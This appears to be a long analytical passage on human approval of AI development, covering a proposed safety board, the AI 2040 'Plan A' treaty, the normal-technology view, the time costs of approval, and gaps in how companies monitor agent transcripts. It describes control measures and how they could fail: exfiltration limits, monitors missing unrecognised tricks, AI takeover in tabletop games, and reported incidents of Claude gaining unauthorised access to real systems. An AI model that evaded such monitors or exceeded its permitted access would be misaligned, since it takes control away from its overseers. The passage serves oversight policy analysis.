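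Hastings-Woodhouse would also choose the members differently. Several of the people who vote on Agent-4 run the company that built it, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the decision-makers stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. She suggests appointing experts much as members are appointed to the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. To limit the new board's power, she would have it judge technical safety and leave geopolitical strategy to others, though she concedes that the two overlap.

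Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff, and the board would make the final decision. The President could also order an immediate halt. One separate team would audit the project's safety practices, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. By contrast, OpenBrain's safety team can only ask the company's leaders to stop.

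Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a hard limit on how much AI may accelerate the research. She reasons that if work goes 30 times faster, people may need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on oversight. She does not propose a figure, but a limit based on how much human reviewers can check would probably rule out Safer-3, which speeds research up to 200 times the normal rate, long before anyone built Safer-4.

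These powers make a model more likely to obey, though they don't guarantee it, mainly by requiring approval before the model has the access it would need to resist. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers will be able to write watertight safety cases for much more advanced models by the time they can train those models. She therefore expects that a project following her rules would have to pause and take longer to reach artificial general intelligence.

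## Approval as a lasting limit: AI 2040 and the normal-technology view

Hastings-Woodhouse's board could halt one American project, but it would have no authority over a Chinese one. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes that the US and China jointly restrain their AI companies, so that officials can refuse dangerous steps for years without giving a rival the lead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect human decisions to set the pace without any treaty, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Plan A recommends a way for officials to refuse dangerous steps, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how quickly organisations will decide to change.

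### A recommendation in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an August interview, Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said that 2030 was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, the project's lead, and that he himself expected superintelligence sooner. The writers use a method he calls "scenario scrutiny". They work out year by year what would happen if governments adopted a policy, because many plans turn out not to work when examined this way.

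The scenario mixes recommendations with predictions. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the main policies are recommendations and nearly everything else is a forecast of what would follow from them. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. America's refusals of dangerous models are therefore recommendations, while China's decision to sign is a prediction.

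### The deal and its approval steps

AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. The candidates argue over whether to race ahead, slow down a little, stop AI development or make a deal with China, and the winner makes a deal. Alexander explains that China accepts because its leaders also fear that events are moving too fast, and because they are losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Kokotajlo is less sure about the first reason. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and think time is on their side.

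Neither government trusts the other, so the deal starts with locating AI chips. Only a few companies design them, only a few factories make them, and sales records show where most of the chips already in use are. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of them. New training then stops for about six months in 2029. Engineers refit the existing data centres so that they can only serve customers, and build separate research data centres that both countries can inspect. Other countries with large AI programmes or a part in the chip industry join over the next year or two.

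After that, a more capable model has to get past several decisions:

- The US and China set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, at the same time and at the same rate. To do so, they have to agree which capabilities are too dangerous for now and when some risk is worth accepting.
- The two governments also decide which methods to allow. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, gives the example of a new design that learns from less data, which could speed up progress, but is also easier to interpret.
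- National regulators decide whether their own companies may create and deploy particular models. They rely on safety cases that outside researchers can also examine.
- Data centres that serve customers run only models on an approved list.

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still do the training. There is no global regulator, and Kokotajlo says the misconception that bothers him most is that he wants one. Governments can see each other's decisions immediately, and when one dislikes another's decision, the two "yell at each other, bargain, threaten, plead". He hopes this will develop into a more formal process in which technical experts make the judgement calls.

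Much of the plan's enforcement comes from the approved list. A company cannot quietly sell access to a model that its regulator has rejected, because the data centres will not run it. The plan also covers internal deployment, which OpenBrain left out of its promise to the British government in *AI 2027*. An AI that does AI research counts as an extreme risk, so it must run inside the research data centres, under special controls and with its activity recorded.

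### The halt at expert level

From the early 2030s, the two countries raise the ceiling on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the top human experts in practically every profession and works faster and more cheaply. Companies can keep copying these systems but cannot make them more capable.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the safety case for the expert-level systems rests mainly on control, meaning they could not escape or do much harm even if they tried. Regulators therefore do not need to believe that the systems share human values. The systems stay in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and refer anything suspicious to people. Human experts and AI systems that pretend to be hostile keep testing the defences. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the ceiling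 is set below that level.

One of these defences is a limit on how fast data can leave a research data centre, about one megabyte per second in *AI 2040 transparency plan*. At that speed, a terabyte would take almost twelve days to leave. Alexander writes that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. At one megabyte per second, that implies a file of more than 600 terabytes, so he presumably has much larger models or a tighter limit in mind. A thief would also have to hide the theft in traffic that the operators copy to a public database.

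During the halt, enormous numbers of expert-level systems work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. If they fail, the halt can continue indefinitely. The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to go ahead, not on the sceptics as it was at OpenBrain.

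The halt applies to capabilities, and the economy keeps growing extremely fast. In the scenario, output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments find even this too disruptive, so they limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and letting companies trade permits. Kokotajlo doesn't count this cap among the plan's core principles.

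Plan A eventually ends human approval for a few extreme decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Governments give AI the final say over these once researchers are very certain that the systems are aligned, which the scenario places around 2040. Presidents and party leaders still decide ordinary policy, but if one of them orders a nuclear launch during a coup, the AI refuses. Alexander adds that people should be willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the aligned systems advise it.

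### Research in the open

The AI Futures Project wants the public to see nearly all frontier AI research, including code, experiments and the written reasoning of the AI systems involved. Model weights, some of the data and customers' conversations with chatbots would stay private. Anyone could buy computing time in a research data centre and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's own staff.

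*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three more restrictive arrangements. In one, "filtered transparency", researchers and inspectors work inside a secure boundary and publish edited reports. In another, "algorithmic security", they cannot leave or send out any information.

| Arrangement | New training runs | How well outsiders can judge safety cases | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
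|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Allowed | Very well | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Allowed | Depends on the editing | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Allowed | Not at all | 14% |
| Shutdown of large-scale research | Banned | No new safety cases | No new algorithms |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the project invites security experts to improve them. It chooses the leakiest arrangement because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects. Under today's secrecy, officials would have to consult employees of the companies they regulate, since nobody else would know enough. Consulting rival companies and academics as well would help, but the government would have to choose the right ones. Full publication lets anyone point out a flaw in a safety case before the regulator accepts it.

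Openness may also make the rules easier to write. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that regulators would not have to specify every edge case in advance, because informed outsiders could object as soon as a company violated the spirit of a principle. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to object.

Companies would also have less reason to race. For example, many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in text that people can read, but a company might gain an advantage by abandoning this practice. If rivals could copy the new method immediately, the company would gain little, and its model would be harder to monitor.

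Kokotajlo was the team's strongest supporter of full openness, while some of his colleagues thought more ordinary audits would probably be enough. He considers full openness perhaps the least likely part of the plan to happen.

### Why a refusal costs less

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses about three months by refusing to rely on Agent-4, which lets DeepCent catch up. When the US and China both refuse to raise a shared ceiling, however, neither gains on the other. Kokotajlo stresses that America keeps its lead in compute throughout, so a president can refuse to raise the ceiling without giving up the country's advantage.

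This protection is weaker for decisions below the ceiling. If the American regulator rejects a model and the Indian regulator approves a similar one, the Indian company can sell something its American competitors cannot, and those competitors will press their government to relent. American officials would have to persuade India to reverse its decision or the whole group to lower the ceiling.

Each side must also believe that the other is not cheating. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, according to an excerpt a reader quotes in the discussion on its blog. Alexander reports that a project with the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

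The plan also has to prepare for the deal collapsing. Compute would keep growing while the deal was in force, so a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres without killing anyone. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, because an attack in those places would be less likely to start a world war. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before it.

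The rules may allow an indefinite halt, but a regulator who is still refusing approval in the 2040s would be relying on a much shakier agreement. Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that arms-control agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited Russian and American nuclear weapons, in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms will also make dangerous models cheaper to train, until hidden projects become impossible to police. He thinks the two countries have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

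### A limit on research compute

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had started with domestic regulation. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China, and Kokotajlo came to agree that the scenario was "too DC-brained". Many Americans want stricter rules whatever China does. China might also take an American proposal more seriously if the US had already accepted burdensome limits at home. Those limits would also help if AI progressed faster than expected.

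His main example is a limit on how AI companies divide their compute. He estimates that they use perhaps half for research and training, and he would require them to use 80% for customers and 20% for research. If his estimate is right, research would have 60% less compute and customers would have 60% more. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% or 50%. He gave these numbers off the top of his head, and he proposed the limit as a rule for American companies, not as a term of the treaty.

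Such a limit takes one of the decisions in the earlier example away from the company. The head of research could still choose which projects get chips, but she could not take more chips from customers. The limit is easy to enforce because inspectors only need to know roughly what a data centre is doing. Nobody has to judge a safety case and risk being fooled by it. But the limit treats dangerous and harmless training runs alike.

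One of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises showed how a limit on compute can go wrong without transparency. Players restricted compute severely but could not see how companies were using what remained. Few people could work with the models, so alignment hardly advanced in several years. Then a new administration removed the limits, development accelerated, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened in about two games.

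### The odds and the expected failures

The AI Futures Project gives a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. He told 80,000 Hours that Plan A is the least bad plan he knows, and he expects what happens in practice to be worse.

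Recent events have encouraged him. After the scenario came out, a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. He told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition. The Trump administration had also moved quickly from opposing AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model, which he takes as a sign that governments can change course.

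He thinks the plan's most likely failure is that regulators approve AI systems they wrongly believe are safe. The danger is greatest in the first years, before regulators have gained experience and outside scientists have had time to study the published research. The approval would still be binding, because the officials could refuse and might well have refused other models. Binding approval gives people the chance to stop a dangerous system, but they can still misjudge it.

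The second most worrying failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. Countries would stop sharing information, assume the worst about each other and start racing again. Kokotajlo thinks they would be no worse off than without a deal, provided they destroyed the new compute.

The project has run about 100 exercises. In roughly ten of them, the players started with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A, and those exercises went much better on average. In the others, leaders sometimes agreed on a drastic shutdown, but usually too late, for example after an AI had escaped. Ten exercises are weak evidence about how well such an agreement would work, and because they started with it in place, they are no evidence about whether governments would reach it.

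### Critics of the plan

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes the most detailed objection to the approval process. He imagines that an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training technique, and India's lenient regulator lets it through. Academics notice that the model seems smarter and write to the American agency, whose staff of only 200 are also handling complaints about biased European models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest the technique may make models more inclined to scheme, but by then the president would have to confront several world leaders over an ambiguous score.

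In this story, nobody refuses approval, because no single step seems worth a diplomatic crisis. The reader doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and expects countries that bend the rules to gain an advantage. He would limit chips and the machines that make them, since governments can count those. He acknowledges AI assistants would help the regulators, but doubts they would fix the dysfunction.

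He therefore suggests that governments dismantle the chip industry's most advanced factories. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10–20 years to rebuild before they could race again. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world without other advanced computers than under Plan A, where its rivals would have far more compute.

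Another critic objects to publishing research, because someone might discover an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He would restrict what researchers may tell each other. The project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases, but it was open to stronger measures if there were political will for them.

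A related complaint is that openness might not discourage racing, because researchers like to publish and a company can profit from being first even if others copy it later. Romeo Dean, who worked on both scenarios, found the point about publication compelling when podcast hosts raised it. He agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, not transparency. This reliance on regulators makes the overloaded agency in the Indian example a more serious problem.

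Doubts about China are harder to answer. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that a covert project might be worthwhile for China even if it was unlikely to win, because the deal would slow America down. This is a good reason to be suspicious if China signs. But the deal would also slow China's public projects, and a covert project could have its new data centres destroyed if anyone discovered it.

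Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, asks why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. If AI companies became deeply unpopular by 2028, a candidate could promise to take them over. The government would then both build and approve the models, and a regulator might find it harder to refuse its own government than a company.

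### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and its economic effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They separate progress in AI methods, such as a better language model, from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. A breakthrough in methods can happen in months, while adoption has to wait for people to change their habits, organisations and laws.

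"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years.

They also show why a slow approval can be justified. Epic, a medical-records software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who has not yet recognised the illness. A hospital would have been right to insist on its own trial before adopting the tool.

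Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. They expect market pressure to support this, because poorly controlled AI systems will make too many expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, with a strong safety record, kept expanding, while its competitor Cruise closed after a serious accident.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan update the position. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects the world. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

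In the earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued against plans like Plan A. They warned that drastic policies meant to contain superintelligence could do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power. The AI Futures Project also fears concentrated power and tries to avoid it by letting many companies in many countries catch up. But its plan still needs inspectors in every large data centre, which would be a heavy burden if the danger never came.

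### Adoption in society and approval inside a company

Both views hold that people's need to adapt limits how fast AI can change society. Kokotajlo expects AI systems that think 100 times faster than people to change society much less than 100 times faster. He also thinks that if AI had stopped improving in July 2026, its spread over the next 20 years would have been comparable to the arrival of the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that.

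Alexander thinks adoption could speed up. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists, but in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he suggests that a sufficiently capable AI could install itself, connect to the company's systems and train the staff. But he considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay. An AI that can set itself up in a hospital overnight may still have to wait for approval from the hospital's lawyers, its doctors and a government agency.

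Those approvals are very different from the ones inside an AI company. Thousands of hospitals decide separately whether to use a product they did not build, and one hospital's refusal does not affect the others. The head of research who releases chips to her AI agents works for the company that built the agents. She does not need an outside supplier, a retrained workforce or, usually, a regulator's permission, and her company benefits directly from faster research, so decades of slow adoption elsewhere are poor evidence of how long she will take to release the chips.

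Evidence from AI companies suggests they change much faster than factories did. In six months, Claude came to lead a much larger share of Anthropic's research, and automated monitors already do most of the reviewing. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when leaving those until last would be much better for the world. They can do this even if everyone else adopts AI slowly.

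The normal-technology view therefore supports the claim that AI will affect society gradually, but it only indirectly supports the claim that people will keep binding approval over training runs and internal deployment. If customers adopt AI slowly, companies will earn less and have less money for chips. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks, so companies may still need people to choose the research. But they would need people because AI lacked the ability, which would not show that they had decided to keep authority in human hands or that anyone would use it to refuse approval.

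## How much time approval costs

How much an approval step slows research depends on how fast the rest of the work goes and whether that work has to stop during the wait. If the work speeds up, a five-day wait that was a minor nuisance one year can become the slowest part of research the next.

### The same wait in a faster cycle

As an illustration, suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, including 5 days of waiting for the head of research to approve a large training run. If AI makes the other 95 days of work go 50 times faster, that work takes 1.9 days and the whole cycle takes 6.9. Research as a whole then goes only 14.5 times faster, and the share of the cycle spent waiting for approval rises from 5% to 72%.

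By Amdahl's law, the cycle can never run more than 20 times faster while approval takes 5 days. Doubling the agents' speed-up from 50 to 100 raises the overall speed-up only to 16.8. With the agents' speed-up still at 50, cutting approval to one day raises the overall speed-up to 34.5, and abolishing approval raises it to about 53. A one-day review therefore gives the company about half of the gain it would get from abolishing approval.

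The example assumes that AI speeds up everything except approval. If the training run itself still takes months, five days matter much less.

### Approval in an accelerating loop

When each improvement speeds up the next, a fixed delay takes up a growing share of the time. Davidson and Houlden assume no pauses in their simulation, but it is easy to add one to a simplified version. Take their median r of 1.2, and suppose the first doubling of software takes 30 days. If p is 1 and software has no ceiling, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1), or about 0.89, times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take

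30 × (1 − 0.89^10) / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 188 days.

If research stops for 7 days after each doubling while the company decides whether to use the improved system, ten doublings take 258 days, 37% longer than they would without the pauses. Approval takes 7 of the 37 days spent on the first doubling, but 7 of fewer than 18 days by the tenth.

After n doublings, the next one takes 30 × 0.89^n + 7 days, where the 7 days are for approval. The first term shrinks towards zero, so growth settles at one doubling a week, which is still exponential but at a steady rate. Because each doubling takes at least a week, software cannot improve without limit by a fixed date. It would without the approval delay, since the doubling times would then add up to no more than about 275 days, however many doublings there were.

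A doubling every week is still about 13 times the recent pace, which Davidson and Houlden put at one every three months. To hold software to the recent pace, the company would need to spend three months on each approval. A short fixed delay can therefore prevent runaway acceleration but still allow much faster change than people are used to.

The delay varies a lot with the assumptions. At Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3, doublings shorten more slowly, and ten of them take 258 days without approval and 328 with it, an increase of 27%. Those figures assume the first doubling takes 30 days, but Davidson and Houlden's median is just over 11. Starting from there, approval stretches ten doublings from about 97 days to 167. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the week spent on approval becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. Approval therefore slows progress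 most when progress is fastest, which is also when people have most reason to want approval.

### A week of deliberation in AI 2027

The progress multiplier is another way to measure a pause. OpenBrain's multiplier is roughly 50 in September 2027. The other values below come from the takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland.

| Multiplier | Progress at the old pace postponed by a one-day halt | Postponed by a one-week halt |
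|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 5 weeks |
| 25 | Between 3 and 4 weeks | Nearly 6 months |
| 50 | 7 weeks | About a year |
| 250 | 8 months | Nearly 5 years |
| 2,000 | 5.5 years | 38 years |

These figures make the delay from deliberation look longer than it is. If the committee stops all research for a week, OpenBrain reaches the same point only one week later, whatever the multiplier. If it holds up a single training run while other research continues, the delay is even shorter.

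OpenBrain's leaders fear losing their lead, which the story measures in calendar time. A two-month lead is long enough for about eight one-week deliberations. The committee could spend a week on each of its few most important decisions, but not on every new version of a model that the company updates daily.

A rival may also take longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival has fewer of these ideas left to learn from as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The extra time doesn't last, because both sides' compute keeps growing. After both have paused for two years, the rival could close the same gap in under six months. A rival with as much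 compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even without that pause.

### How much waiting there is now

Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of this waiting would let a session finish in a fifth of the time. Removing only the approval steps would save less, because sessions also wait for other kinds of human input.

For the company, the gain is probably even smaller. Someone with five such sessions open has, on average, one agent working at any moment. Each task finishes late, but the person makes up for much of the idle time by working on other tasks. Keeping all five agents busy would also take about five times as much compute. Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether idle agents matter to the business.

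Human attention is scarce, though. At 250 words a minute, an engineer or researcher at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. An engineer quoted by Hochstein complains that agents present trivial and urgent requests with the same level of concern. A request that needs a minute's thought can therefore wait for hours behind others that matter less. Some employees have responded by having one agent sort the other agents' requests.

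### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest way to save time is to ask less often. Suppose the five days in the first example consist of twenty requests for experiments, each taking a quarter of a day. If the company replaces them with a single one-day decision about the release, it gets the speed-up of 34.5. The head of research can also study that decision properly, instead of glancing at twenty small ones. But she no longer sees an experiment before it runs, so this works only if the experiments are safe.

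The agents can also work on other projects while they wait. In the same example they work for 1.9 days and then wait for 5, so rotating among four similar projects would keep them busy. Each project still takes as long as before, but the company completes more of them. This helps less in the accelerating loop, where the next round of research depends on the system that is waiting for approval.

Rotation also assumes that the request spends most of the five days waiting for review. If the head of research needs all five days to study it, she can approve only one project every five days, however many agents she has, and running four projects at once just creates a queue. To keep up with agents that finish a project every 1.9 days, the company would need three people with her expertise.

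A company can also start a training run provisionally and review it in its first week. If reviewers reject one run in ten, the company wastes a week of compute on that run instead of delaying all ten by a week. However, reviewers may find it harder to stop a run already under way than to refuse a proposal. This method also suits internal deployment poorly, because a week of access might be enough for a misaligned model to do lasting damage.

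Companies can go further and review work only after it has happened. The agents then never wait, but this is no longer an approval step. Pistillo and colleagues measure the delays from the agent's action to the monitor's warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to kill the run. In that time, an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person, like Agent-4, would do as much thinking as a person could in nearly six days.

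Review can also fall behind when many warnings arrive together. Staff at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to review at that rate. People would presumably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week. Reviewing afterwards therefore works best for mistakes that people can still reverse weeks later.

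Finally, people can set limits in advance. The head of research could let agents start any experiment below a certain amount of compute and ask her only about larger ones. She decides once, and approval takes no more time until an experiment reaches the limit. But a limit covers only the dangers she thought of when she set it. Pistillo and colleagues similarly point out that automated filters on agents' actions block only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories.

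### What delay can buy

A company can do safety research while it waits for approval, so the time is not necessarily wasted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually everything.

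Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan treats these figures as assumptions for a scenario, not as estimates.

The monthly hazard, meaning the rate at which the catastrophe would occur if it has not happened yet, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

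F is the capability of the company's best model, and speed is how fast F rises. The term h(F) is the danger of having such a model in use, which continues every month even if nobody trains a better one. The term k(F) × speed is the danger of moving to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both dangers.

In this model, slowing down makes people safer only because safety research adds to S during the delay. Without that research, the company would still take the same steps in capability and face the same total danger from them, and it would spend more months exposed to the models it already has.

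Gan calculates what one month of pause is worth:

hazard avoided = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total remaining hazard, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the period A is 1.386, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe, since 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. With the usual 5% of compute going to safety, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so the month reduces total hazard by about 0.117.

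By the same formula, one week of review at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. If the company moves its idle research compute to safety work for that week, the reduction is about 1.5 points. That is a large reduction for one week if the assumptions are even roughly right. If nobody does safety research during the week, the chance of catastrophe rises slightly.

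A year's pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% at full speed to 15%. The knowledge gained in that year reduces all later hazard to about a tenth, and the year itself adds very little risk because the first model is not very dangerous. Many people think 75% is too high. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the same calculation would leave about 3%.

The pause is worth much less near the end. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the company is already using a dangerous model and little is left for new knowledge to prevent. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing for an extra month stops being worthwhile just before month 16. In the final days, waiting a week with no safety research would carry about a 13% chance of catastrophe if the company kept using its newest model. A committee that wants a long review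 at that stage should first restrict the model, as OpenBrain's committee does in the slowdown ending.

A later pause can be better than an early one. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned from weak models no longer applied to strong ones, the best time to start the pause would be just after month 9. Waiting until then would reduce the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

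Delay also reduces the value customers receive. Among plans that keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling and the delay under a year, the one that loses the least value puts all compute into safety for the first seven and a half months. Under that plan, customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. The company can catch up on research with a smaller share of its compute, because its compute keeps growing while it waits. After a full year's pause, it could repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

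Gan's results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan chose the value at which a year's delay would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a system of safety cases could achieve. The results therefore show how much delay would help if that judgement were right, but they are not evidence that it is.

Gan also calculates what happens if safety research is less productive. Meeting the ceiling requires enough safety knowledge to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

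In the model, every planned step eventually goes ahead, so the delay from approval helps only by allowing time for research. This leaves out the possibility that reviewers find a dangerous AI model and stop it. If they could recognise the danger, even a review that took a single afternoon could reduce the risk.

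## Whether approvers can judge what they approve

A reviewer needs expertise and information, as well as time, to recognise a dangerous model. The head of research could study a request for a week and still approve a bad one, because she can't understand the agents' work or because she is never shown the important part.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of shortfall an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It defines oversight as the extent to which people understand the research and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking the agents' output for errors.

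They also distinguish the oversight a company could provide from what it does provide. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of expert review a week, and the company's experts have 60 hours available but spend only 40 of them on review. The project is then 60 hours short of the review it needs. The company could cover 20 of those hours right away with the experts it has, but the other 40 require more experts, better tools or less work to check.

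Automation can make approvers' work harder while leaving them less able to do it. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to check, and each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger advance than earlier ones. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge they used to get from doing it themselves. Some results may also be harder to follow, for instance because they use unfamiliar mathematics.

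But automation can also narrow the gap. Agents may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. They leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them more continuously than human employees would accept. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, unless the company gives them other work. Chan and colleagues therefore treat a widening gap as a possibility to measure, and do not claim to have found one. They propose measuring, among other things, how many defects reviewers miss and how long those defects take to surface, though a company learns this only after oversight has failed.

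Remarks by employees at AI companies suggest that some of them are losing their understanding of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. It also quotes an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I don't understand why". These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

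### How much people read

At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. Automated filters and AI summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50. The numbers come from two company documents, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million a week and that people read at most one in a million.

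OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions go to further review. Both companies' figures are incomplete, because Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform and OpenAI monitors its models in most settings but not all.

These shares count only dedicated safety review. They exclude, for example, an engineer reading her own agent's code before merging it, so people see more of the agents' work than the figures indicate. Most transcripts presumably contain nothing a safety reviewer would need to read anyway.

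Reading a tiny share of the transcripts can be enough if the filter is good. Suppose agents seriously misbehave in ten of a week's transcripts. If the monitors and filters pass on nine of them, people will see nearly all the misbehaviour while reading one transcript in a million. But if the agents use a trick that the monitors do not recognise, people will see none of the misbehaviour, and reading 500 transcripts instead of 50 would hardly help.

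Reviewers can miss a case if a filter leaves it out, as happened in a search by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its search for relevant transcripts, which used an AI agent, missed a set that contained a fourth case. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

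Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Someone reading 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would probably have needed tens of thousands of years to find the first incident, or more than 400 years if each incident filled a hundred transcripts. The collection included tests and training runs, so the rate in everyday internal work may differ, but random reading is clearly impractical for finding such rare events.

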